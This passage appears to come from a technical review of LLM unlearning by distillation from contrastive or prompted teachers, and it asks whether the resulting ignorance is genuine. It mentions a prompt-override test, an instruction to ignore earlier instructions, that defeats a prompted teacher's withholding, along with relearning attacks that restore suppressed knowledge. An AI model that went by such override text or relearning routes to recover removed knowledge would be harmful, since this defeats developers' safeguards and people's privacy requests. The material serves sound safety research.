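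The main advantage of hard labels is that they avoid the need to store full distributions or run the teacher again during training. A full distribution over Llama 2's vocabulary has 32,000 numbers, so storing one for each of the 3.1 million tokens in the 2023 forget set would take about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per number. A label also depends only on which token scores highest, so a somewhat wrong offset strength often doesn't change it.

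Soft targets can express uncertainty, which a single label cannot. Liu and colleagues, who improved on name replacement, trained their students on full distributions. Averaging over more substitute names made the target flatter and answers such as "I don't know" more common. With 20 names, the student answered that the information was unavailable for over 90% of questions about the forgotten people, although it was trained on Wikipedia pages that contained no questions. On TOFU, a target based on one name matched the retrained model better than an averaged one, because the retrained model's predictions are more sharply peaked.

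### Forward and reverse KL

The KL divergence gives different results depending on which distribution comes first. With the teacher's probabilities q first, as in KL(q ‖ p), it is called forward KL. Reverse KL puts the student's probabilities p first:

reverse KL = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) explains that this penalises a student for giving low probability to any token that is likely under the teacher. Reverse KL weights each token by the student's probability, so it penalises the student for favouring tokens that are unlikely under the teacher, and largely ignores likely tokens that the student leaves out. The cross-entropy loss in ELM gives the same training steps as forward KL because the two differ only by an amount that does not depend on the student.

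The next example uses invented probabilities for a person's birthplace, where "Karachi" is the fact to forget. Neither student matches the teacher. Student A gives the other three cities the right relative probabilities but still gives "Karachi" a quarter of the total. Student B avoids "Karachi" but puts almost all the probability on "Lahore".

| | Teacher | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
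| Karachi | 0.001 | 0.250 | 0.001 |
| Lahore | 0.599 | 0.450 | 0.959 |
| Islamabad | 0.300 | 0.225 | 0.030 |
| Multan | 0.100 | 0.075 | 0.010 |
| Forward KL | – | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Reverse KL | – | 1.17 | 0.36 |

Forward KL is lower for the student that leaks the fact, because the teacher gives "Karachi" so little probability that the error there adds very little to the total. Reverse KL is lower for the student that has forgotten the fact, even though this student matches the rest of the distribution poorly.

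Forward and reverse KL both reach zero only when the student matches the teacher exactly. Wu, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, proved this for softmax outputs and showed it on small artificial distributions, where training with either loss matched the target after 200 epochs (passes over the data). Early in training, forward KL fitted the teacher's likely tokens better, while reverse KL fitted the unlikely ones better. Unlearning usually stops within about ten epochs, so this early difference can determine the result.

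Their gradient formulas show how it arises. If a training step could change the logits directly, forward KL would change each one in proportion to qᵢ − pᵢ, and reverse KL in proportion to

pᵢ · (log(qᵢ / pᵢ) + R)

where R is the current value of the reverse KL. Suppose the teacher gives "Karachi" a probability of 0.0001 and the student already has the other cities in the right proportions to one another.

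| Student's probability for "Karachi" | Change under forward KL | Change under reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | −0.99 | −0.14 |
| 0.50 | −0.50 | −2.30 |
| 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.63 |
| 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.05 |

Reverse KL is slow to lower the probability of a token that the student is nearly certain of. Once that probability has dropped to one half or below, reverse KL pushes about five times as hard as forward KL and so removes more of the remainder. *ToDi*, by Jung, Yoon and colleagues, similarly describes forward KL as boosting tokens that the student underestimates and reverse KL as suppressing those it overestimates.

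In ordinary distillation, where a small model learns from a large one, forward KL is often the better choice. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) trained a 546-million-parameter student from a 1.82-billion-parameter teacher and got a cross-entropy of 2.42 on the data with forward KL and 2.70 with reverse KL. But that student has to learn which tokens are likely, whereas an unlearning student already writes good English and has to make a few tokens less likely.

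### RKLU

Wang and colleagues built RKLU (reverse KL-divergence based knowledge distillation for unlearning) on this difference. RKLU keeps the clipped offset from 2023 but drops name replacement and hard labels.

The TOFU experiments use Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model and a teacher built with an offset strength of 8. The student starts as a copy of the baseline model and is trained to minimise the reverse KL divergence to this teacher, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and 32 examples per step. Training uses only the forget set, though a retain set can be added.

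On the task of forgetting 10% of the authors, RKLU without a retain set had a forget quality of 0.52 and a utility score of 0.55. Negative preference optimization, the closest rival under the same conditions, had 0.10 and 0.26. When both methods also used the retain set, negative preference optimization improved to 0.40 and 0.50, and RKLU to 0.65 and 0.58.

Some damage does not show in the utility score. RKLU's answers about real authors and world facts remained good, but without a retain set, its answers about the invented authors it was supposed to remember had an overlap of only 0.51 with the correct answers. Training on the retain set raised this to 0.66. Average accuracy on general tests of reasoning and knowledge fell from 58.3% to 57.3%.

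To isolate the effect of the loss, Wang and colleagues trained two students from the same teacher, one with each form of KL.

| Authors to forget | Forget quality, reverse KL | Forget quality, forward KL | Probability of correct answer, reverse KL | Probability of correct answer, forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 5% | 0.79 | 0.00003 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| 10% | 0.52 | 0.00000001 | 0.04 | 0.26 |

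On the two larger tasks, the forward-KL student is easy to distinguish from the retrained model, although the two students' answers overlap with the correct ones about equally. The students differ in how much probability they leave on the correct answer, as in the example of Students A and B.

Each figure comes from the epoch, out of ten, in which forget quality first peaked. A developer could not stop at that epoch in practice, because finding it requires a retrained model. The values also vary between runs. The preprint of *RKLD* (Wang, Zi and colleagues, 2024) gives negative preference optimization a forget quality of 0.58 on the smallest task, while the published version gives 0.90. Variation of that size cannot explain a gap of more than seven orders of magnitude on the largest task.

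Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the advantage of reverse KL. First, it concentrates on the tokens whose probability the teacher lowered, which both the gradients and the leftover probabilities support. Second, it keeps the student from learning the teacher's high-probability tokens, some of which are likely only because softmax redistributed the probability taken from other tokens.

The second reason does not hold at the start of training, when reverse KL also raises a rival name that the teacher has promoted by accident. The first reverse-KL step changes each token's logit in proportion to pᵢ(ō − oᵢ), where pᵢ is the student's probability for token i, oᵢ is the offset subtracted from that token's logit, and ō is the average offset weighted by the student's probabilities. The logit of every token with no offset therefore rises in proportion to the token's current probability, as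 it does under forward KL. In the earlier example, where clipping lowered "Hermione" and softmax raised "Ron" from 0.60 to 0.83, both losses raise Ron's logit by 0.86 for every 1.00 they lower Hermione's.

Forward KL can also work well with a different teacher. Liu and colleagues used it with name replacement and got the best forget quality in their own comparison on the 10% task. Their teacher gives high probability to plausible facts about a substitute person, so the student benefits from copying its likely tokens. In a clipped target, the likely tokens are just the ones the offset left unchanged, and the useful information is mostly in which tokens the teacher gives low probability. The best loss therefore depends on which part of the target is reliable. Distilled Divergence Decoding also uses reverse KL, but its paper did not compare it with a forward-KL student.

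RKLU computes its teacher from two fixed models, so the target cannot improve as the student forgets. Vasilev and colleagues identified the same drawback in UNDIAL, and Unilogit addresses it by recomputing its targets from the student's current predictions. Recomputing targets also carries a risk, however. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) found that reverse KL tends to make a student's predictions more concentrated than the teacher's, and that when the teacher is derived from the student, any such change carries over into the next target.

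### The Harry Potter test

For the Potter novels, Wang and colleagues used 400 passages of 512 tokens as the forget set and lowered the offset strength to 4. After five epochs of unlearning, they gave each model the first 200 tokens of a passage and measured how much its continuation overlapped with the original, using BLEU and ROUGE-L. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia text and averaged accuracy over general tests.

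| | BLEU | ROUGE-L | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.33 | 16.33 | 11.83 | 57.66 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 1014 | 41.57 |
| Negative preference optimization | 0.37 | 4.65 | 21.51 | 56.45 |
| RKLU | 0.35 | 3.94 | 12.64 | 57.01 |
| Same teacher, forward KL | 0.73 | 7.87 | 12.76 | 57.11 |

RKLU combines low overlap with little damage to the model's general abilities. But Wang and colleagues warn that the overlap scores are only a rough indication of forgetting, since nobody knows how a model that had never read the novels would continue these passages. They therefore did not mark any overlap score as best.

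The warning applies especially to the choice of loss. The two students have almost identical perplexity and accuracy, although Wang and colleagues say that reverse KL has significant benefits for utility here. The students differ mainly in overlap with the original text, and lower overlap is not necessarily better. Any fluent continuation shares common words with the original, so a ROUGE-L score below 4 may mean that RKLU suppressed more than the model had learned from the novels.

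### Why the student does better than its teacher

The contrastive teacher performs poorly when used directly as the unlearned model, but a student trained on its targets performs well. Wang and colleagues attribute the teacher's poor performance to how the reinforced model learns. The baseline model has already learned the forget set thoroughly, so further training adds little to the reinforced model beyond the exact wording and generalises poorly to paraphrases. When a question is reworded, the two models barely differ on the fact, so the offset is small and the teacher gives the baseline's answer. TOFU's forget quality is based on paraphrased answers, so it reflects this weakness. On unrelated text, the subtraction also changes predictions that should stay the same.

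The student avoids both problems because its training uses the teacher's outputs only on the original wording of the forget set, where the offset works. Training changes the student's weights to make "Karachi" less likely there, and those changes also affect its answers to other versions of the question. The teacher's formula does not generalise in this way.

Wang and colleagues did not measure the offset on paraphrases directly, but this explanation is plausible and fits results from other methods. ULD's offset also generalised poorly until its training data included reworded questions. Liu and colleagues' student models carried their uncertainty over from encyclopedia pages to questions. Distilled Divergence Decoding scored slightly below its teacher, as expected when the teacher already works on new wording. The explanation also fits the damage to RKLU's answers about the retained authors,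 since changes that carry over to paraphrases can also carry over to similar questions about other people.

### "Hina Ameen was born in ___"

Wang and colleagues use one question to show how forgetting can go wrong. They took unlearned models that had to forget 5% of the invented authors in TOFU and asked each model for the birthplace of one such author, Hina Ameen, who was born in Karachi. They then gave the model the start of the answer and listed the five most likely completions.

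| Method | Answer to the question | Five most likely completions |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Gibberish | AG, Ames, AMman, Avenue, Renton |
| Training on "I don't know" | Unable to answer | karachi, Karachi, Islamabad, Kuwait, Delhi |
| Direct preference optimization | Answer not available | Karachi, karachi, my city, Punjab, a full stop |
| Negative preference optimization | Aden, Yemen | Auckland, Karachi, Rami, Islamabad, Khirabad |
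| Task arithmetic | Lahore | Karachi, Lahore, Peshwar, hometown, Amritsar |
| Same teacher, forward KL | Kashmir, Pakistan | Lahore, Islamabad, Karachi, Peshawar, Gujranwala |
| RKLU | Lahore | Lahore, Islamabad, Multan, Faisalabad, Abbottabad |

Gradient ascent shows over-unlearning, because the model no longer predicts a city where the sentence needs one. The two methods that teach refusals show partial unlearning. Their models decline to answer the question, but they still state the fact when given the start of the sentence. Direct preference optimization trains a model to prefer one answer, here a refusal, over another. Task arithmetic uses the same reinforced model as RKLU but subtracts 2.5 times the change in its weights. The correct city is still the resulting model's first completion.

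According to Wang and colleagues, the model ideally predicts that a city belongs in the blank but cannot identify which one. RKLU's list fits this description, and Karachi is third in the forward-KL list.

Judged against a retrained model, the forward-KL list might be the better one. The paper notes that Hina Ameen is a common name among South Asian Muslims, and Karachi is Pakistan's largest city. A model that had never heard of her could easily guess Karachi, so its absence from the top five may indicate over-suppression. The paper doesn't give the retrained model's completions, which would settle the question.

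The evidence against forward KL is stronger when the fact is harder to guess. When asked for the main genre of Wei-Jun Chen, another invented author, the forward-KL student correctly answered "sustainability", an odd genre, while RKLU's student answered "architecture".

### Starting from fresh weights

All of these students start from weights that have already learned the forget set. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this still matters when the target is perfect, using models small enough to retrain from scratch without the forget set. One baseline model, with 100 million parameters, was trained on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and its retrained counterpart was trained only on the English. Another baseline learned all four arithmetic operations, and its counterpart learned only addition and subtraction.

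The researchers trained two students to match the retrained model's outputs on both the material to keep and the material to forget. One student started from the baseline model's weights and the other from random weights. Both matched the retrained model almost perfectly. The researchers then trained all the models on the forgotten material for up to 500 steps, tried ten learning rates, and recorded the best result an attacker could have achieved at each point.

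The student that started with the baseline's weights relearned Korean, or multiplication and division, much faster than the retrained model, while the student that started with random weights relearned at about the same speed as the retrained model. This experiment used the retrained model's actual predictions, which contrastive logits only estimate, so a better offset formula cannot by itself make an edited model resist relearning.

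A retrained teacher is normally unavailable, so Lee, Foote and colleagues next used models unlearned with existing methods as teachers. They trained a randomly initialised student to match each teacher on unlabelled pretraining data, using forward KL. Forward KL makes sense here because the student has no memorised tokens to suppress and has to learn which tokens are likely. The students resisted relearning far better than their teachers, though the result depended on the teacher's quality. In arithmetic, the weakest result came from an RMU teacher that had kept only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction.

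Training from scratch is expensive, so they also developed a compromise called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs them by distillation from the undamaged version. If θ is the unlearned model's weights and N is random noise, the student starts from

(1 − w) · θ + w · β · N

where w sets how much of the old model to discard and β scales the noise. At w = 0 the student keeps all its old weights, and with both w and β at 1 it starts from random ones. Higher values of w gave more resistance to relearning but required more training to repair the model. In the language experiment, a w of 0.2 already helped noticeably, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55.

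At its strongest setting, UNDO produced a model that resisted relearning about as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data. It used 60% to 80% of the computation that retraining would take, and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. For the model that Eldan and Russinovich edited in a couple of GPU-hours, 60% to 80% of the original training would be roughly 110,000 to 147,000 GPU-hours. UNDO therefore saves little computation compared with retraining. The larger saving is that developers don't have to search the entire training set for material to remove. The extra computation is also small for a developer who already plans to distil the model into one that is cheaper to run.

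For WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions, Lee, Foote and colleagues used a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and a milder setting, with w at 0.25 and no noise. UNDO again slowed relearning under seven kinds of attack, but MMLU accuracy fell by 4.9 points on average, and some other methods offered a similar balance between robustness and general knowledge. They suspect the repair was too short, because it used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

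They did not test a contrastive teacher. A fresh student has to copy its teacher on all kinds of text, but RKLU's contrastive teacher works well only on the forget set. A developer would probably need to distil twice, first from the contrastive logits into a copy of the baseline model, and then from that edited model into fresh or damaged weights.

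## Whether the result is genuine ignorance

Forgetting can mean at least four things, and an unlearned model may achieve one of them without the others.

| Sense of ignorance | What has to be true | How researchers check |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformed text | The model's writing shows no knowledge of the subject | They read or score its answers |
| Matching probabilities | The model predicts what a model never trained on the text would predict | They compare it with a retrained model |
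| Failed tests | The model does no better than chance on questions about the subject | They give it multiple-choice questions |
| Lasting loss | Nobody can easily bring the knowledge back | They attack the model or train it again |

The 2023 Harry Potter model had almost stopped producing anything recognisable from the novels, yet it still answered most multiple-choice questions about them correctly. A retrained model doesn't meet all four conditions either, because it can beat chance by guessing sensibly and can learn the subject if given the text. Lasting loss can therefore only be judged against how fast a model learns the material for the first time.

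Contrastive targets are meant to match a model's probabilities, but it is not always clear which model's. The generic prediction is that of a model that was not trained on the Harry Potter novels, but for the prompt "Harry Potter studies", Eldan and Russinovich imagine a model with no information about who Harry Potter is, which might continue with "art" or "the sciences". These models are very different, because one trained on the web without the seven novels would still have learned who Harry Potter is from reviews, film news and fan discussions.

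### What unlearned models write

When asked "Who is Harry Potter?", the 2023 model made up an answer, saying that he is "a British actor, writer, and director". A model that had never seen the name might well say the same, since the question suggests someone notable and the name sounds English, but a model that had missed only the novels would not. So although the answer sounds uninformed, it matches what a never-trained model would say only if "never trained" means that every mention of Harry Potter was missing from the data.

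Some of the model's other completions are closer to plain ignorance. It continued "Ron and Hermione went" with "to the park to play some basketball". In a sentence about a scar that burns on the way to the great hall, it wrote "the castle" where the original model had written "Hogwarts". Both continuations use only what the prompt supplies. When a prompt required more, the model made things up again, describing Snape as a character from the television comedy *The Fresh Prince of Bel-Air*.

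Eldan and Russinovich print only one completion for each of these prompts. A single sample cannot show whether the model would always call Harry Potter an actor or would vary its guesses, as a model never trained on the books might.

ULD, which subtracts an assistant model's logits, gave stranger answers. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* asks when and where Isaac Newton was born and shows ULD's answers at three stages of training. After one pass over the data, the model still gave Christmas Day and a slightly garbled version of his birthplace. After five, it wrote that Newton "was never born" and then described him as an English mathematician and physicist. After ten, it wrote that he "never existed" and was a fictional character.

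The paper calls ULD's outputs sensible, and they are better than those of gradient ascent, which ended by repeating "Christmas", a word from the answer it was supposed to forget. But denying that someone existed is different from lacking information about him. A model that had never been trained on Newton's name would have no basis to deny that he existed, and could not have supplied his profession. ULD's answer is made up, and a user might find it more misleading than a wrong birthplace.

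The subtraction itself may cause the denial. The assistant memorises whole answers, including their ordinary opening words, so subtracting its logits makes "Sir Isaac Newton was born" an unlikely opening. The model may then start with "Sorry", and an apology leads naturally to a claim that there is nothing to report.

ELM, which uses expert and novice prompts, produced something closer to pretended ignorance. Gandikota and colleagues asked an ELM model about the role in cancer of a protein from the Epstein–Barr virus. The answer began with a suggestion of something "more fun and carefree", followed by a passage on computer viruses and a question about whether "the novice writer" really did not know about a connection to the virus. It ended with television and video games.

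The question doesn't mention a novice, and only the frozen teacher received the novice prompt during training. The student seems to have learned some of the prompt's vocabulary. The formula could encourage this because the target favours whatever makes a passage look more like a novice's work, and a remark about a novice writer may do that as effectively as a lack of biology knowledge.

In another sample, the same method's answer to a question about vaccine development began "Maybe alphaviruses are alpha dominant", which reads much like someone guessing from the name. But the answer then said the subject "sounds too dangerous to pursue". This shows that the ignorance is feigned, because someone who knew nothing about the subject would have little reason to think it dangerous. The remark about danger is deliberate, because it echoes the warning sentence in ELM's fluency training, which Gandikota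 and colleagues note developers can reword.

### The argument for novice prompts

The case that two prompts can produce ignorance has four premises:

1. A model's predictions change when a prompt tells it to write as an expert on a subject and then as a novice.
2. The tokens that the expert prompt favours are the ones that carry knowledge of the subject.
3. Under the novice prompt, the model predicts what someone without that knowledge would write.
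4. A student trained on the contrast keeps predicting this way on new text, without either prompt.

If all four hold, the student should behave as if it had never learned the subject.

The change in predictions is easy to observe, and ELM's test with random targets suggests that the contrast carries some useful information. The favoured tokens are less clearly linked to knowledge, since experts and novices also differ in style. Several methods generalise fairly well from training passages to new questions. The weak premise is that a model that knows a subject can predict as someone who does not.

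Imitating a novice is harder than writing badly, because the model has to predict which facts a novice would lack and what they would guess instead. Its training data may be a poor guide. Real novices seldom begin by saying they know nothing about the subject, and text that does introduce someone this way is often written by an author who knows the subject and is portraying someone who doesn't. A novice prompt may therefore produce a knowledgeable writer's idea of a novice.

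ELM needs only a weaker form of the third premise, however, because its target scales up the difference between the two prompts' predictions instead of using the novice predictions directly. If the novice prompt removed only a tenth of the effect of every piece of knowledge, a multiplier of ten could make up for it. Partial suppression is therefore enough if it is uniform. If the prompt removed nine-tenths of one fact's effect and a third of another's, the right multipliers would be about 1.1 and 3, so no single multiplier would suit both.

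### How well models play people who know less

Forecasting provides a direct test, because a model really is ignorant of events that happened after its training data ends. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from forecasting tournaments. About 200 were settled before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs, and about 276 after the latest. They told the models to use only knowledge from before January 2023. If the instruction worked, the models would forecast the earlier events no better than the later ones.

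Accuracy was measured with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. The instruction closed 48% of the gap between the two sets of questions. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because elections and wars get far more coverage. Brier scores are not log-probabilities, so these percentages do not translate directly into offset strengths, but a single multiplier cannot correct suppression that varies this much between topics.

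Leaked knowledge explains the worse scores on later questions much better than difficulty does. Li and colleagues compared two models on questions settled in the last quarter of 2024, before the first model's training data ended but after the second's did. The first model, whose training data could include the outcomes, scored 0.136, and the second scored 0.204 (lower is better). On questions settled after both models' training data ended, the first model did slightly worse, at 0.23 against 0.21.

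The leaked knowledge still affected the models' probabilities but rarely appeared in their written reasoning. Among models trained specifically to reason, 98.8% of the reasoning texts did not mention events after the cutoff, yet these models had a larger remaining gap than the others (0.097 against 0.067).

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, found a similar split in opinion surveys. They had five models play people with little knowledge of a field and rate obscure but real items, such as food additives and brands, on a scale from 1 to 7. For each real item, they invented one with a similar-looking name, such as "Psyllyer humb" for psyllium husk. They also told the model that its character had never heard of the item. A character who truly knew nothing should rate the two about the same.

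When asked directly, in 96 questions to each of two models, the characters never claimed to know a real item. But they rated real items with a good reputation 0.32 points above their twins. The difference was positive for all five models and ranged from 0.19 to 0.41. For items with a bad reputation, the average difference was close to zero because real household chemicals scored 0.57 points below their twins, while real brands scored 0.63 above theirs. A check that averages over many subjects can therefore miss leaked knowledge about each of them.

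In a version without the explicit statement of ignorance, the prompts still lowered the average rating of well-regarded real items to 3.89, compared with 5.51 from a character with expert knowledge. The items' twins averaged 3.37, so the prompts removed about three-quarters of the difference between expert and twin. Lee and colleagues also warn that the invented names may not match the real ones perfectly and that they have no ratings from uninformed people for comparison.

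Role-playing a schoolchild works worse. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, collected nearly 72,000 answers to reading questions from 2,359 Norwegian pupils aged about 8 to 11. The pupils got 69% right. Six models told to answer as a typical fifth-grader, and reminded that the child might make mistakes, got 96% to 99% right. The most capable models were generally the least realistic. Random guessing matched the pupils' spread of scores more closely than any model did.

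Taking information away from the model helped. Balog and Bakken had it read a text and note down at most four facts, then removed the text and asked the questions. For one model, this cut the gap between its average score and the pupils' from 28.5 percentage points to 3.1. Randomly changing correct answers to wrong ones until the averages matched did not reproduce which questions the pupils found hard. An unlearned model's score on a knowledge test has the same limitation, since the model can reach the right total while getting the wrong set of questions wrong. The comparison with unlearning is loose, though, because the answers were in the text and the pupils lacked reading skill more than facts.

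Models prompted to act as novices can miss the intended skill level in either direction. In chess, *StudentSim* (2026) found that models told to imitate a particular student sometimes solved problems beyond that student's level and sometimes missed ones the student would have solved. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) found that models imitating a novice's reasoning wrote accounts that were too smooth and coherent, and overestimated how often real learners would succeed. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports that models struggle to "unknow" things, but that models without chat training can reproduce many false beliefs typical of real people. Models may therefore be able to imitate a novice well, even if a short prompt does not reliably make them do so.

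Song, Guo and Lin (2026), in *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, used unlearning to make a better artificial novice for human students to teach. They used questions about the Python programming language and adapted the improved name-replacement method of Liu and colleagues. The unmodified 7-billion-parameter model got about 85% right. After unlearning, accuracy fell to about 75% at the mildest setting and below 50% at the strongest ones.

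The unlearned model is misinformed as much as ignorant. Its training targets replaced each correct answer with three plausible wrong ones. In one example, it confidently explained that a Python keyword hides an earlier error for security reasons, when the keyword links the new error to the earlier one. Song and colleagues state in the abstract that unlearned models resemble novices more than prompted models do, but they compare the unlearned models with the unmodified model and leave the comparison with prompts to future work.

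Together, these studies count against the third premise as stated. Prompts change a model's reports about its knowledge more reliably than they change the influence of that knowledge. The unevenness the studies found is a reason to expect the offset to be too weak for some facts and too strong for others. But the studies do not show that ELM's contrast must fail, because none measured the token-level difference that ELM uses.

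### Invention, admission or refusal

Suppose a model has been trained to forget an obscure author, and someone asks it where the author was born. It could name a plausible city, say it does not know, or decline to discuss the author. People who want a model to forget disagree about which response is right, and the answer depends on their reason for wanting it to forget.

If the retrained model would guess, then by the definition of unlearning, the unlearned model should also invent plausible answers. Invention leaves the fewest traces, but it spreads falsehoods, and an invented birthplace or criminal record could be worse for a real person than the truth. Admitting ignorance avoids that harm, but whether it matches the retrained model depends on the rest of that model's training. A chat model that has learned to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar names would do so here too. Models trained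 on TOFU probably tend to guess, because their retain set contains thousands of confident answers about invented authors and no admissions of ignorance.

A refusal does not imply ignorance, so it is honest if the model still has the information. It suits dangerous knowledge, where the developer mainly wants the model not to help, but it is a poor way to meet a person's request to have their personal details erased.

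Liu and colleagues come down on the side of admission. They list five criteria for removing a person from a model:

- The model gives no correct information about the person.
- It still answers unrelated questions, including ones about other people and places in the same documents.
- Its replies to questions about the person are sensible and relevant.
- It does not make up facts about the person, and admits that it does not know.
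- It still withholds the facts when someone tries to trick it into revealing them.

Only some of these would hold for a retrained model. The rule against making things up can conflict with matching the retrained model's probabilities, as Liu and colleagues found when they compared averaging over many substitute names with using one. Which version is better depends on the sense of ignorance one cares about.

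The paper's measure of invention could count ULD's false claim that Newton never existed as a success at avoiding made-up facts. The measure is the share of answers that GPT-4 judges to treat the information as unavailable, and the examples of such answers include saying that the person does not exist.

Two methods from 2026 train a model to withhold information rather than to imitate a model that was never trained on it. Both give a frozen teacher an instruction that the student never sees, then train the student to match the teacher's predictions, without subtracting one set of predictions from another.

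*DUET*, from January, prompts its teacher to answer as if it had never known about the Harry Potter series, but the paper favors a clear refusal and explicitly rejects invented answers. The student learns from the teacher's raw logits for the 1,000 most likely first tokens of the answer. Training uses only 100 questions about the novels and 100 on other subjects, with no correct answers or sample refusals for the novels. Afterwards, words like "None" and "Unfortunately" replace names from the books as the most likely first tokens.

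| | Original model | Prompted teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with correct answers, Harry Potter | 40.0 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| The same, after an instruction to ignore earlier instructions | 40.6 | 37.6 | 7.3 |
| Overlap with correct answers, other questions | 84.3 | 80.1 | 78.3 |
| MMLU accuracy | 61.5 | 61.5 | 61.5 |

The second row shows why it helps to move the behaviour into the weights. The teacher stops acting ignorant when someone overrides its prompt, but the student still acts ignorant. This rules out one simple way around the training, but a model that still had the knowledge and had only learned to refuse could also pass this test.

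Low overlap is also an imperfect measure of forgetting. When *DUET* gave the teacher an irrelevant instruction, to shorten its answers, the resulting student's overlap on Harry Potter questions still fell from 40.0 to 27.6. So some of the reduction under the proper prompt may come from changes in wording.

DUET also lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 63.7% to 29.4%, close to chance, while ordinary training on refusals left it at 64.8%. The drop suggests a deeper effect than learning to decline, but it does not show that the knowledge is gone, because multiple-choice tests often read the answer from the first token, which is where DUET trains the student.

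Pang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *LEAF-OPD*, published in November, looked at what happens after the first token. Their student writes an answer without any special instruction, and the instructed teacher then gives its own prediction at every position in that answer. The researchers measured how strongly the instruction opposed each token of a factual answer:

Δ = log P(token | instruction, text so far) − log P(token | text so far)

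A negative value means that the instruction makes the token less likely. In one example, the question is where the invented author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born, and the answer is Kuwait City. The teacher politely refused when asked directly. But when it had to continue the factual answer, the instruction made only the first token much less likely, and its effect faded quickly as more of the answer appeared.

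This is a problem for any method that uses prompts to simulate ignorance. A model told to withhold a fact may still state it once the sentence has started, unlike someone who does not know the fact. ELM compares its prompts on existing passages, so their effect could fade in the same way, which would fit the very large offset strength it needs.

Pang and colleagues repaired their weak teacher with a short round of extra training on refusals. They accepted a teacher only if the average of −Δ exceeded 1 over the whole answer and also over its second half. An average of 1 corresponds to making each token about 2.7 times less likely. On TOFU, the student's overlap with the correct answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.74 with the weak teacher and reverse KL, and 0.003 with the repaired teacher.

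On a benchmark about 200 celebrities, the method lowered the average score for revealing facts about them from 76.9 to 16.0, compared with 24.2 for the next-best method. The score on related people who should have been unaffected fell from 87.6 to 77.1. On the MUSE news articles, the score for knowledge the model was meant to keep fell from 55.2 to 32.5, so teaching a model to withhold facts does not by itself limit the effect to the intended subject.

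### Whether an observer can tell

The TOFU results from *LEAF-OPD* also show how visible withholding is. The task was to forget 1% of the invented authors.

| | Llama 2, 7B | Qwen3, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with correct answers, original model | 0.985 | 0.933 |
| Overlap with correct answers, retrained model | 0.408 | 0.386 |
| Overlap with correct answers, LEAF-OPD | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Forget quality, LEAF-OPD | 0.014 | 0.097 |

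The retrained models' answers shared many words with the correct ones, even though the models had never seen the correct answers. The models wrote fluent guesses in the same form, and some answers are easy to guess. For example, a person might guess that a man called Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait. The LEAF-OPD models' answers shared almost no words with the correct ones. A person who read a few answers from each could probably tell the two kinds of model apart easily.

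Forget quality, the standard statistical test, is less sensitive to this. The LEAF-OPD version of Qwen3 is indistinguishable from a retrained model at the test's usual threshold of 0.05. This is partly because 1% of TOFU is a small sample, just two authors with 20 questions each. The test also doesn't measure what the model writes. Pang and colleagues report both the highest forget quality and the lowest overlap as successes, but the overlap is far below the retrained model's, which is strong evidence that the two models differ.

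An observer without a retrained model for comparison can look for implausible gaps in a model's knowledge. The ULD model that denied Newton's existence still gave the correct birth dates and birthplaces of Aristotle and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, a combination that no ordinary set of training data would produce. Even perfectly simulated ignorance of a famous subject is suspicious, because any model trained on the web should know who Newton or Harry Potter is.

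Removing an obscure subject is easier to hide, and whether it stays hidden depends more on the choice of output. A plausible invented answer looks like any other wrong answer. "I don't know" doesn't stand out if the model also gives that answer for other obscure people. A refusal specific to one name reveals that someone treated that name differently, which could expose a person who had asked for privacy. Abnormally low probabilities can also reveal the removal, even when the text looks normal.

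An auditor could adapt the invented twins from the persona study by Lee and colleagues by asking the unlearned model about the forgotten person and several made-up people with similar names, then comparing the answers. A model with no information about the person should treat all the names alike. If the unlearned model refused to answer only about the real person, or gave the true birthplace less often when asked about that person than when asked about the invented ones, it would still distinguish the person from a stranger. The test would not require a retrained model, but it would work only for people obscure enough that a model never trained on the forgotten data would have no information about them.

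Passing such a test would still reveal little about whether the knowledge could return. A 2025 comparison of eight unlearning methods found that ELM models kept knowledge that standard tests did not detect. Song and colleagues intended their artificial Python pupil to relearn, so they retrained it on the questions it had forgotten. Its accuracy rose at every strength of unlearning but never fully reached the original level. Some of the gain may be new learning, because the experiment, like ELM's fine-tuning test, did not include a model that had never been trained on the material.
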